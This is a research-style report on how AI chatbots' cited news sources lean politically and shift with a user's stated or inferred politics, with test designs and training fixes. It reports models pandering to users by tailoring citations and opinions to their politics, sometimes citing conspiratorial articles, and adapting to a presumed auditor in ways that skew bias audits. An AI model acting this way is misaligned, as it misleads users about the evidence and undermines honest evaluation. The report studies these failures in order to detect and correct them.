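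The memory worked about as well for center publishers such as Reuters, so the models may have been following a stated taste rather than tailoring citations to the user's politics. Still, the political effect can be just as large. If a right-leaning outlet appears in 39 more answers out of 100, and each time takes one of the three places from a center outlet, the average lean moves 0.13 to the right, as much as it did with the Republican memory. A person who says they enjoy Fox News also isn't necessarily asking for it to be cited whenever they have a question about elections.

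The media-distrust memory is harder to classify because it didn't mention a party but moved citations to the right about as much as the Republican memory. It also raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 points. All of that increase came from the Claude models, because the GPT models never cited those articles. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers, up from 24%. Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20% and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, but neither change was significant. The articles rarely appeared near the top of an answer, and some answers may have cited them to criticize the claim.

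However, the user in this memory was also developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. A model could reasonably treat that as the user's research topic, which would make an article alleging fraud more relevant. Part of the effect may therefore be a response to the research topic rather than to the user's politics.

Results for individual models are less reliable than the averages because each is based on at most 50 pairs of answers. Opus 5.5 moved 0.133 to the right when the memory mentioned a houseplant, more than the 0.073 it moved with the Republican memory. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had individually significant shifts with the Republican memory.

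All six models had the same instructions, memories and search results, so differences between them must come from the models themselves. But neither Hagar nor anyone else whose experiments appear in this section varied how the models were trained, so the results can't show whether the behavior came from raters, web text or another part of training.

### Chatbots that find their own sources

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) used live search to test the whole path from cue to citation. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and sea-level rise. They repeated the requests daily for a week in May 2025 and compared the lists with Google News, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

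The GPT and Claude models listed outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini listed outlets slightly to its left. As with Google's AI Overviews, this is compatible with the finding of a leftward default slant, because Google's results lean left too. Google News featured the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* more prominently than the AI systems did.

To test tailoring, Minici and colleagues added a short description of the reader to the instructions. The descriptions combined wealth, sex, age, and left or right politics, giving 16 readers. No description significantly changed the political lean of the cited outlets, even when the researchers pooled all the right-leaning readers.

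This is evidence against strong tailoring in those models, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers give no effect sizes for this part of the study. They also report how left and right readers each compare with a reader who had no description, not how they compare with each other. Suppose the outlets moved 0.05 to the left for left-leaning readers and 0.05 to the right for right-leaning ones. The two groups would be 0.10 apart, which is easier to detect than the 0.05 between either group and the reader with no description.

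A much smaller test also found no link between the user's politics and the news stories ChatGPT chose. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, one of the eight requests to ChatGPT was for three news articles from March 2025. The researchers compared 30 articles by subject, not by outlet. But most of the stories changed when they repeated the request on another day, which could easily have hidden an effect of the user's politics.

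In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found a very different result with longer conversations. They had an AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five users ranging from an extreme liberal to an extreme conservative. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. They argued for their views without stating their ideology, and stopped when they judged that the chatbot agreed or never would. The researchers also recorded the news outlets each chatbot recommended.

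The table shows how Grok's recommendations were divided among the five users, with the outlets grouped by their AllSides ratings.

| Simulated user | Left | Lean left | Center | Lean right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Mainstream liberal | 21% | 43% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Centrist | 12% | 24% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Mainstream conservative | 4% | 8% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
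| Extreme conservative | 3% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 52% |

Each column adds up to about 100%. If Grok had ignored the user's politics, every figure would be near 20%. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservatives, and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberals. The table doesn't show what share of each user's list came from each kind of outlet, so we can't calculate a lean score to compare with Hagar's 0.16.

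Bisbee and colleagues report that ChatGPT also matched outlets to the user. But they say it recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wide range of users, while Grok did the same with conservative outlets, particularly Fox News. The table only weakly supports the claim about Grok, since just 5% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets went to centrists and liberals.

Book recommendations show ChatGPT's pattern more clearly. The researchers classified 61 frequently recommended authors, who accounted for about half of the two chatbots' recommendations. ChatGPT made 51% of its recommendations of liberal authors to the two liberal users and 29% to the two conservatives. It made 14% of its recommendations of conservative authors to the liberals and 76% to the conservatives. ChatGPT suggested liberal authors fairly widely but conservative authors mostly to conservatives. The models in Hagar's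 experiment similarly leaned left by default and shifted mainly for Republicans.

The simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. The researchers' instructions also describe the extreme conservative as contemptuous of legacy media and the extreme liberal as sharply critical of concentrated media power. If the users voiced these opinions, the chatbots may have been responding to them as well as to the users' politics, much like the models with the media-distrust memory.

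### Why the results differ

The four experiments on sources differ in almost every part of their design.

| Experiment | Systems | Political cue | Task | Effect of the user's politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minici and colleagues | Three models available in May 2025 | A phrase describing the reader | List recent articles from a live search | None significant |
| *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* | ChatGPT-4o | Four opinions, stored as memories or instructions | Give three news articles | None seen |
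| Hagar | Six models available in October 2026 | One sentence in memory | Answer from ten fixed articles, with citations | Small, mainly for Republicans |
| Bisbee and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Grok | Several rounds of argument | Recommend news outlets | Large |

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o showed no clear effect in one experiment and a large one in another. But a new release can change how a system treats its users. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one no longer accommodated liberals. A finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next, even if their average political positions look the same.

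The strength of the cue probably matters more. In Hagar's experiment, which used the same models and search results throughout, the effect was undetectable when the cue was a job, modest when it was a political party, and large when it was a named publisher. Minici and colleagues used a single phrase that mixed politics with age, sex and wealth, which a model could easily treat as background. The users in *AI Pandering*, by contrast, argued about politics at length.

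Longer conversations also give a system more to respond to. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, usually quickly. Over later rounds, their wording continued to grow modestly more similar to the user's, mostly with the extreme conservative. This measures how the chatbots talked, and the outlets they cite may not change at the same pace.

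Live search could make tailoring either smaller or larger than in Hagar's experiment. The fixed results always included three right-leaning articles, so a model that favored them for Republicans could always find some. Ordinary searches may return far fewer, given how rarely systems cited right-leaning outlets in Yang's audit. News also changes from day to day, which makes a small effect harder to detect. But live search could also increase tailoring, because a system can write a different query for each user and get different articles. In Hagar's experiment, the models' queries may have changed with the memory, but the models got the same ten articles anyway. Hagar's software recorded every search, so it would be possible to check whether the queries changed.

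Recommending an outlet is a different task from citing one. Someone who asks which news sources to read wants something that suits them, so their politics is relevant. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT even adjusted its restaurant suggestions to users' politics. Of its recommendations of health-food and vegan places, 39% went to the extreme liberal, about twice an equal share. Few people would object if a chatbot suggested *Jacobin* to a socialist who wanted something to read. But whether a higher minimum wage causes job losses doesn't depend on who is asking. A source cited in that answer has to support a claim, and the outlet the user would most enjoy may have published nothing that supports it.

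## Why each pattern needs its own test

Averaging the sources that many users receive cancels out tailoring, because liberals' lists lean one way and conservatives' lists lean the other. Comparing the two groups cancels out a default slant, because it appears in both groups' lists. A badly skewed system can therefore get a perfect score if a developer runs only one of these tests.

### Default slant, tailoring and the midpoint

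A test that covers both patterns asks the same questions with no political cue, with a left cue and with a right cue. Let *s* be the average lean of the cited sources and *m* the lean of the reference mix. Then

default slant = *s*(no cue) − *m*

tailoring = [*s*(right cue) − *s*(left cue)] / 2

midpoint = [*s*(right cue) + *s*(left cue)] / 2

Earlier sections measured tailoring as the full gap between the two users' sources. Half that gap is easier to compare with the default slant, because it is the distance from each user's sources to the midpoint. The minimum-wage example also used the average of the two users as the default. With real systems it is better to measure the default separately, because what a system cites to someone whose politics it doesn't know may not lie halfway between what it cites to a Democrat and to a Republican.

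Hagar's experiment with stored memories shows the difference. The table lists how each memory shifted the lean of the first three citations, compared with no memory, and the two measures calculated from those shifts.

| | Republican memory | Democratic memory | Tailoring | Midpoint, compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | +0.125 | −0.035 | 0.08 | +0.045 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.243 | 0.000 | 0.12 | +0.12 |
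| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.134 | −0.137 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 have similar tailoring scores, but GPT-6.1 Sol moved only for Republicans while Sonnet 5.5 moved about equally for both parties. (The figures for single models come from at most 50 pairs of answers, so the contrast may be partly chance.)

The midpoint is the average a system would show if every user revealed their politics and the parties were equal in number. GPT-6.1 Sol's citations averaged −0.36 with no memory, and its midpoint is −0.24. If a share *k* of its users reveal their politics, the average is −0.36 + 0.12*k*. An audit with blank accounts would therefore find a slant 50% larger than an audit of the same model using accounts with full memories.

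Averages also depend on who the users are. If a share *r* of users have a right cue and the rest have a left cue, the average lean is

midpoint + (2*r* − 1) × tailoring

In the minimum-wage example, the system that only tailors has a midpoint of zero and tailoring of 0.33. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative users, its average is zero and it looks balanced. If 70% are conservative, its average is +0.13 and it appears to have a slight default slant to the right.

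### What a comparison between users can't show

Suppose a system has a default slant *d* and shifts its sources by the same amount *t* toward each user's side. The conservative's score is *m* + *d* + *t* and the liberal's is *m* + *d* − *t*. Subtracting the liberal's score from the conservative's cancels *d* and leaves 2*t*. A system that cites only left-leaning outlets to everyone would therefore pass this test with a score of zero.

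A strong slant can hide tailoring from a paired test. If the search engine returns only left-leaning pages, the system has no right-leaning ones to offer conservatives, so the test detects no tailoring. If the developer then fixes the search engine so that it returns pages from both sides, the test may detect a large gap, even though the model already responded to the user's politics before the fix. A tester who doesn't also measure the default slant could conclude that the fix created the tailoring.

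### When the model guesses who is asking

Even without the political cue, the model may still infer something about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how the model adapts to the person it infers is testing it.

In April 2026 the researchers put questions from three political questionnaires to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and collected 30,990 responses. The key comparison used the 500 survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. The researchers changed only an opening sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They then checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' survey answers. The table shows ranges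 across the six models.

| How the asker was described | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican cue lowered the share by 28–62 percentage points, while the Democratic cue raised it by 10–17. The researchers mainly measured the distance between the model's answers and each party's, and by that measure the Republican shift was about eight times as large. That ratio is unstable because it divides by a very small number. It was about 13 in another of their analyses, and when they averaged four runs, the Democratic cue did not change the average distance from Democrats' answers. The Republican cue had a much larger effect in every analysis.

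To find out why, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and had the models name the answer the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time with the Democratic cue and 19% with the Republican cue. The researchers conclude that the models were already adapting to an asker who wanted a Democratic answer. If so, part of the default slant a test measures is tailoring to an imagined user.

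The asymmetry could also be a ceiling effect, as Hagar suggested for citations, in which models that already lean left have less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel recognize this, and point out that the models that initially leaned furthest left also moved furthest right with the Republican cue (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with firm left-wing views would have resisted the cue.

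The correlation is evidence against fixed views, but it can't show where the models' initial lean came from. If the Republican cue moved every model to roughly the same position, the models that started furthest left would move the most, whatever caused their initial lean. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two smaller checks weaken the case that the models imagine a liberal asker. When prompted to describe the likely asker, the models described a researcher, pollster or similar professional 94% of the time. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. The models may have predicted that the asker wanted the Democratic answer because they treated it as correct.

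The researchers also tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student. The largest shift was 0.035 to the right, compared with 0.47 for the Republican cue on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined liberal researcher, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have shifted their answers more. Törnberg and Schimmel do not say that the lean would disappear with a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write a perfectly neutral one.

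Their experiment measured opinions on survey questions, not the choice of sources. In 91% of the descriptions, the models gave the multiple-choice format as the clue to who was asking, a clue that an ordinary question about the minimum wage lacks. Still, Hagar found a similar asymmetry in citations, and the same two explanations could account for it.

Testers could tell the explanations apart by using questions on which the citations are politically balanced without any cue. If the cause is a ceiling effect, left and right cues should then move the citations by similar amounts. If the model assumes by default that the asker is liberal, the right cue should still move them more, because the model has already adjusted for a liberal.

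### A design that separates the effects

A sound test uses four versions of the user: no cue, a left cue, a right cue and a placebo, such as Hagar's note about a houseplant. The placebo shows how much the citations change when the system receives a personal detail unrelated to politics. The left and right cues should be equally strong. If one user is a "lifelong conservative activist" and the other "usually votes Democratic", a difference in citations could come from the user's side or from the strength of the cue.

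Models can also respond differently to different cues about a user's politics. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models neutral accounts of news events. They varied whether the model also received a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. The models that responded most to opinions were not necessarily the ones that responded most to group labels, and the two cues together generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A test that uses only party labels could therefore pass a system that tailors its sources to users' opinions.

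The wording of the question should stay fixed across the four versions. In *Framing the Narrative*, seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of matched pairs that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Three closed models did so in 4.2%. These results are about the opinions the models gave, not the sources they cited. Testers who want to study wording can vary it separately from the description of the user.

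The test should then run each version of the user through both a fixed search and a live one. The fixed search isolates the model's choice among articles, as in Hagar's experiment, and the live one is closer to what users experience. But a bigger gap in the live search wouldn't by itself show that different search queries caused it, because the model may also have had more partisan pages to choose from.

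Testers can measure the search and the choice of sources separately by recording the pages that each user's live search returns and then swapping them. They give the model the Democrat's pages with the Republican cue, and the Republican's pages with the Democratic cue. The table shows possible results, using invented numbers for the average lean of the citations.

| Cue when the model chooses its sources | Pages from the Democrat's search | Pages from the Republican's search |
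|---|---|---|
| Democratic | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Republican | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The Democrat would normally get −0.30 and the Republican 0.00, a gap of 0.30. Changing only the pages moves the average by 0.14, and changing only the cue moves it by 0.16. In this example, the search and the choice of sources contribute about equally, so a developer who corrected only one would leave about half of the tailoring.

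Several precautions keep chance and timing from looking like politics:

- Testers should shuffle the search results, since a model may favor whatever comes first, but use the same order for all four versions of the user.
- Each version needs repeated runs, because a model can cite different sources when it gets the same question twice.
- The runs should be in random order, in case the provider updates the model partway through.
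- With live search, the four versions should run at nearly the same moment, because the news changes.

Testers also need to choose the scoring formula before seeing the data. Hagar's main score, which divides by the number of articles counted, showed no statistically significant effect of the Democratic memory. When Hagar instead divided by three, even when an answer had fewer citations, the effect was −0.040 and its confidence interval no longer included zero. A tester who chose the formula afterward could therefore pick whether to report a significant effect for Democrats.

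### How many answers a test needs

The required number of answers depends on how small a gap the test should detect and how much the answers vary. If *g* is the full gap between the left-cue and right-cue groups and σ is the standard deviation of the answers' scores, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *g*²

answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For a gap of 0.16, the size in Hagar's experiment, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.6, this comes to about 220 answers per group. A gap of 0.05 would need about 2,260. The large gap of 0.67 in the minimum-wage example would show up with 13.

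Matching each answer generated with a memory to one generated without a memory, as Hagar did, can greatly reduce these numbers because much of the ordinary variation cancels out. Hagar's experiment had 300 answers per memory. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and no matching, the confidence interval for the Republican memory would have been more than twice as wide as the one Hagar reported. Live search would probably add variation, so a test that uses it should start from the larger numbers.

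Repeating a question many times doesn't make up for testing too few questions. If a system tailors its sources on abortion but not on taxes, asking the same tax question a thousand times would not reveal this. Asking 22 questions ten times each produces as many answers as asking one question 220 times, but shows much more about how the system behaves in general.

### Why records of real users mislead

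Comparing the sources that real Democrats and Republicans receive can show a gap even if a system doesn't tailor, because the two groups ask different questions. Suppose such a system's answers about job losses from a higher minimum wage cite sources with an average lean of +0.2, and its answers about poverty cite sources with an average lean of −0.4. If 70% of conservatives ask about jobs and 30% about poverty, the sources they receive average +0.02. If the proportions are reversed for liberals, theirs average −0.22. The difference in questions accounts for the whole gap of 0.24, which is larger than the one Hagar found.

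Real users also differ in where they live, when they ask and what they asked before. Any of these differences could widen or hide a gap, and researchers can adjust only for the ones they recorded.

Researchers faced the same problem when they studied whether search engines personalize political results. According to Hagar, their audits have used identical control accounts to separate personalization from ordinary noise. Any difference between the results of two identical accounts is noise, so only a larger difference between unlike accounts counts as personalization. Hagar cites *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* by Hannák and colleagues (2013) for this method. That audit and a 2018 audit of political searches by Robertson and colleagues found relatively limited personalization.

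Records of what people click also mix the system's choices with the user's. Robertson and colleagues reported a gap between the two in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023). A researcher who looked only at the clicks would have blamed Google for some of what its users chose. Researchers could make the same mistake with an AI system if they counted only the citations people opened instead of all the citations in the answer.

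The reassuring results for search engines may not apply to AI systems, which can store much more explicit notes about a user and write their own search queries. Researchers can still use the same methods, though. They can take questions that real people asked, remove personal details, and put each question to the system with different political cues. The questions are then realistic and the same for every imaginary user.

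### Tests inside training

Outsiders can measure which sources a system cites, but they need access to the training data to find out whether raters caused a slant. To test for a rater-pool slant, a developer would first record the raters' politics, then have Democrats and Republicans judge the same pairs of answers, which should make the same claims and differ only in the outlets they cite. If both groups choose alike, changing the balance between them won't change which answers the pool prefers.

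If they choose differently, the developer can refit the reward model with new weights. In the earlier example, 70% of the raters were Democrats, and the left-cited answer won 59.5% of comparisons. To make the parties count equally, the developer gives each Democrat's choice a weight of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and each Republican's a weight of 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. The left-cited answer's share then falls to 52.5%, and the score gap between the two answers falls from about 0.385 to 0.10. The difference of 0.285 is the effect of having more Democrats than an evenly split pool would.

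The developer should refit the reward model from the same base model each time, and more than once, because two training runs on the same data can differ. If the new weights don't change the score gap, the imbalance between the parties is probably not the cause. The base model may be, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models.

This method needs a reasonable number of raters from both parties. If only 5% of the choices come from Republicans, each of those choices counts ten times, and 10,000 comparisons carry only as much statistical information as about 1,900 equally weighted ones. A few unusual Republicans could then determine the result. If the pool has no Republicans, weighting can't make up for their missing judgments.

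To test for tailoring, the developer can give the reward model the same two answers twice, changing only the description of the user. In the earlier example with a cue that was correct 80% of the time, the left-cited answer scored 0.53 higher than the right-cited one for a user who seemed Democratic. For a user who seemed Republican, it scored 0.32 lower. The change in the score gap is

0.53 − (−0.32) = 0.85

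and a reward model that ignores the user's politics would give zero.

The test should compare the gap between the two answers' scores, not the score of a single answer. A reward model might give lower scores to every answer in a conversation with a Republican. That would not teach the system to cite different sources to Republicans, because training compares answers to the same user, and both answers would have lost the same amount. The average of the two gaps, about 0.10, shows how much higher the reward model scores left-cited answers regardless of the user, so the same four scores can measure each pattern.

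The reward model must receive the description in the same form as in training. If it never received users' memories during training, testing it with a memory reveals little about how it shaped the system. A change in score doesn't prove that the finished system tailors its citations. To check that, the developer should run the crossed test on the system before and after training with the reward model. If the gap between users doesn't change, the tailoring came from elsewhere, such as the first stage of training.

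### What companies and the US government test

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't measure either pattern in the sources a model cites. As Timoneda points out, they mostly vary the political slant of the prompt, not the identity of the user.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scores the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's political stance. OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to that evaluation and doesn't describe a test of cited sources.

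OpenAI found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. In the experiments with user descriptions, the Republican cues had more effect. These results are compatible, because an angry question and a calm statement of party membership are different kinds of cue, and OpenAI's grader scored several faults besides taking the user's side. But they show that testing a model with slanted questions is a poor substitute for testing it with descriptions of the user.

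OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. As the company acknowledges, most responses aren't political. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. Grading answers one at a time also can't reveal tailoring, because each answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with another user's.

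Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing requests, such as arguing for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. An AI grader checked whether the model gave both sides similar depth and strength of evidence, acknowledged opposing views, and complied with both requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%.

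This test comes closest to covering the choice of sources where it refers to evidence. But a model could cite left-leaning outlets in two equally strong essays, and the grader might see nothing wrong. Counting outlets wouldn't be enough to turn the prompts into a test of tailoring either, because essays for the Republican and Democratic plans should cite some different pages.

Anthropic runs an even-handedness test before each model launch, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The company also ran more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections to check its models' use of web search. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, but the company did not report which outlets the models cited.

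US federal rules don't require a test of sources either. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires contracts for language models to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the memo to its contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

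The memo requires agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, documentation about the model, resources for users and a way for users to report biased outputs. Agencies may also request the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of politically oriented prompts, and can ask about features that make a model cite its sources. But the memo sets no limit on how far the sources may lean and doesn't mention comparing the citations that different users receive.

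The neutrality principle is also hard to apply to these two patterns. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, and a slant from an unbalanced rater pool may be unintentional, though the principle also requires more generally that models be neutral and nonpartisan. The ban has an exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A user who asks for conservative sources has clearly prompted the result. It is much less clear whether the exception applies when a system cites conservative outlets because of a memory the user has forgotten or never saw.

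## How to correct each pattern without causing the other

A developer that finds a default slant may want more varied raters, but adding Republicans to an all-Democratic rater pool introduces disagreement from which the system can learn to tailor its citations to each user's politics. A developer that finds tailoring may want a system that treats everyone alike, but that system may give all its users the slanted list that only some of them received before.

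### Recruiting, reweighting and juries

The most direct way to correct a slant from the rater pool is to recruit more raters from the underrepresented party or give their choices more weight. In the minimum-wage example, going from 70% Democrats to an even split lowers the share of answers citing left-leaning outlets after training from 87% to 62%. The mix of raters needed for equal citation of both sides depends on the question and the outlets, so no single mix suits every topic. New raters also don't remove a slant that comes from the base model or the search engine.

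Those figures come from the two-answer model, and no published experiment has tested the remedy on cited sources. The closest empirical evidence is about answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative rater pools. Their five-country dataset showed the weakest preference for such answers, but differences other than the raters could explain that result.

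*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a more flexible method. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives, and the system uses that jury's predicted verdict. The developer can change the jury without collecting new ratings.

Gordon and colleagues tested this on social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model with no information about the raters. A version given only the raters' groups, such as party, race and gender, was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individual raters, so a developer who balances a pool by party alone may overlook a lot of disagreement within each party.

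When 16 content moderators designed their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard model's on an average of 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that divided the raters. Nobody has tried the method on news sources.

A jury needs raters who disclose their politics, and that information could leak. Whoever picks the jury could pick a biased one, so Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing its composition. They also describe juries that change with the content, for example with more women when a comment is about women. For citations, a jury that changed with the user's apparent politics would be another way to tailor sources to the user.

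### Rewarding answers that both parties approve

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), gives a developer another way to combine ratings. Users write notes that add context to a post, other users rate them, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system, predict the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

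predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. A note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also uses.

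The system fits these numbers to the ratings by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The fit therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to shared politics before it raises the note's own score, *i*ₙ.

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of an answer that cites a liberal magazine, while 65% of each party approve of one that cites a wire service. In a pool that is 70% Democratic, the magazine answer wins on plain approval, 72% to 65%. If the formula places Democrats at +1 and Republicans at −1, it splits the magazine answer's approval into 60% that doesn't depend on viewpoint and 30 points that are added for Democrats and subtracted for Republicans. The wire-service answer's 65% doesn't depend on viewpoint at all, so it now wins, 65% to 60%.

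That result depends on where the formula puts zero, because it infers viewpoints from the ratings, without data on the raters' parties. If zero falls at the average viewpoint of the lopsided pool, the magazine answer's score goes back up to 72%. A developer who knows the raters' parties can avoid this by averaging the two parties' approval rates directly.

In surveys of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that Democrats rated notes chosen by this method about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

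*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzed 2.8 million ratings of 41,128 Community Notes. A note that linked to a highly biased website was about 7% less likely to be rated helpful than one that linked to a website with little bias, and links to biased sources on either political side lowered a note's chance of being rated helpful. The study used raw votes rather than the Community Notes ranking, but *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) found that the ranking also filters out notes with lower-quality sources.

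However, a scoring rule can choose only from the sources that people or search engines supply. Solovev and Pröllochs found that, among notes whose links had a Media Bias/Fact Check rating, about 52% cited left-leaning sources and 14% cited right-leaning ones. Left-leaning sources were more common even though raters penalized them somewhat more than right-leaning ones.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using the cross-party score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note, and the language model would be rewarded for the note's predicted helpfulness, adjusted for raters' viewpoints. The method is meant for writing notes, and nobody has tested it on the citations in AI answers.

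The main drawback is that people from both sides have to rate the same answer. In the Twitter pilot, quality filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. One filter dropped people whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, which could exclude a dissenting minority. Accurate reporting that one party dislikes may also score poorly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's official version places everyone on a single line, so it can miss disagreements that don't follow the main divide.

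### Hiding outlet names

If raters can't see that a passage comes from CNN or Fox News, they can't judge it by the outlet's name. The developer also has to remove the name from the reward model's input. Hiding the name should weaken both patterns, because Democrats and Republicans would have less to disagree about. But raters can sometimes guess an outlet's politics from its text, and some of their preferences may be about the content.

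Nobody has tested hiding source names from raters. The evidence comes from finished models, which cited left-leaning articles less often when Dai and colleagues removed the names, though some lean remained. Hiding names from raters stops them from teaching the system new preferences, but a base model that already favors the *New York Times* will keep doing so unless the names are also hidden when it chooses its sources.

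The drawback is that raters can't use a source's name to judge its reliability, so they can't tell a Reuters report from the same claim on a website that regularly invents stories. Community Notes raters seem to use source names this way, since they mark down notes that cite highly biased websites.

A developer could replace a source's name with a reliability rating, so that raters see "strong record of accuracy" instead of "Reuters". Raters would still have information about the source's reliability, but it would depend on whoever assigns the ratings, whom conservatives may not trust. A published list of ratings is still easier to inspect than the preferences inside a reward model.

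### Removing the user's politics from training

A developer can keep a reward model from learning to favor tailored answers by removing political cues before the model scores them. Stored memories and profiles are easy to delete, but wording is harder to neutralize because a neutral rewrite of "job-killing wage mandates" also removes the user's concern about jobs, which a good answer should address.

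Another approach keeps the cues but teaches the model to ignore them. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used training questions in which an invented user agreed or disagreed with a claim. The user's name, age, university and opinion varied at random, while the correct answer depended only on the claim. The claims came from 17 public datasets, and the researchers dropped any that the model couldn't already judge correctly, since it might otherwise learn to answer at random.

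The trained models repeated the user's view less often on questions with no correct answer, including political ones, with reductions of 4.7% to 10.0%. When users endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the larger models stopped agreeing, but the smallest model began agreeing every time.

These weren't strict pairs in which only the user's identity changed. The method also needs a correct answer to train on, and a question about the minimum wage has no single correct list of sources.

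Consistency training avoids this problem by using the model's own answer as the target. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question with no hint from the user, then trained it to give the same answer when the user suggested a wrong one. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models without making them less accurate on ordinary questions.

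For citations, a developer would record the sources a model cites when it has no political cue, then train it to cite the same ones when a memory identifies the user as a Republican or a Democrat. Nobody has published this experiment. The training would probably reduce tailoring, but Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training doesn't teach a model new good behavior. If the sources the model cites without a cue lean left, it would learn to cite those sources for everyone.

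Consistency training could go wrong with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose citations moved only for Republicans in Hagar's experiment. Perfect consistency training would give Republicans the same −0.36 as everyone else, instead of about −0.12. This would remove the tailoring but move the average for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from −0.24 to −0.36.

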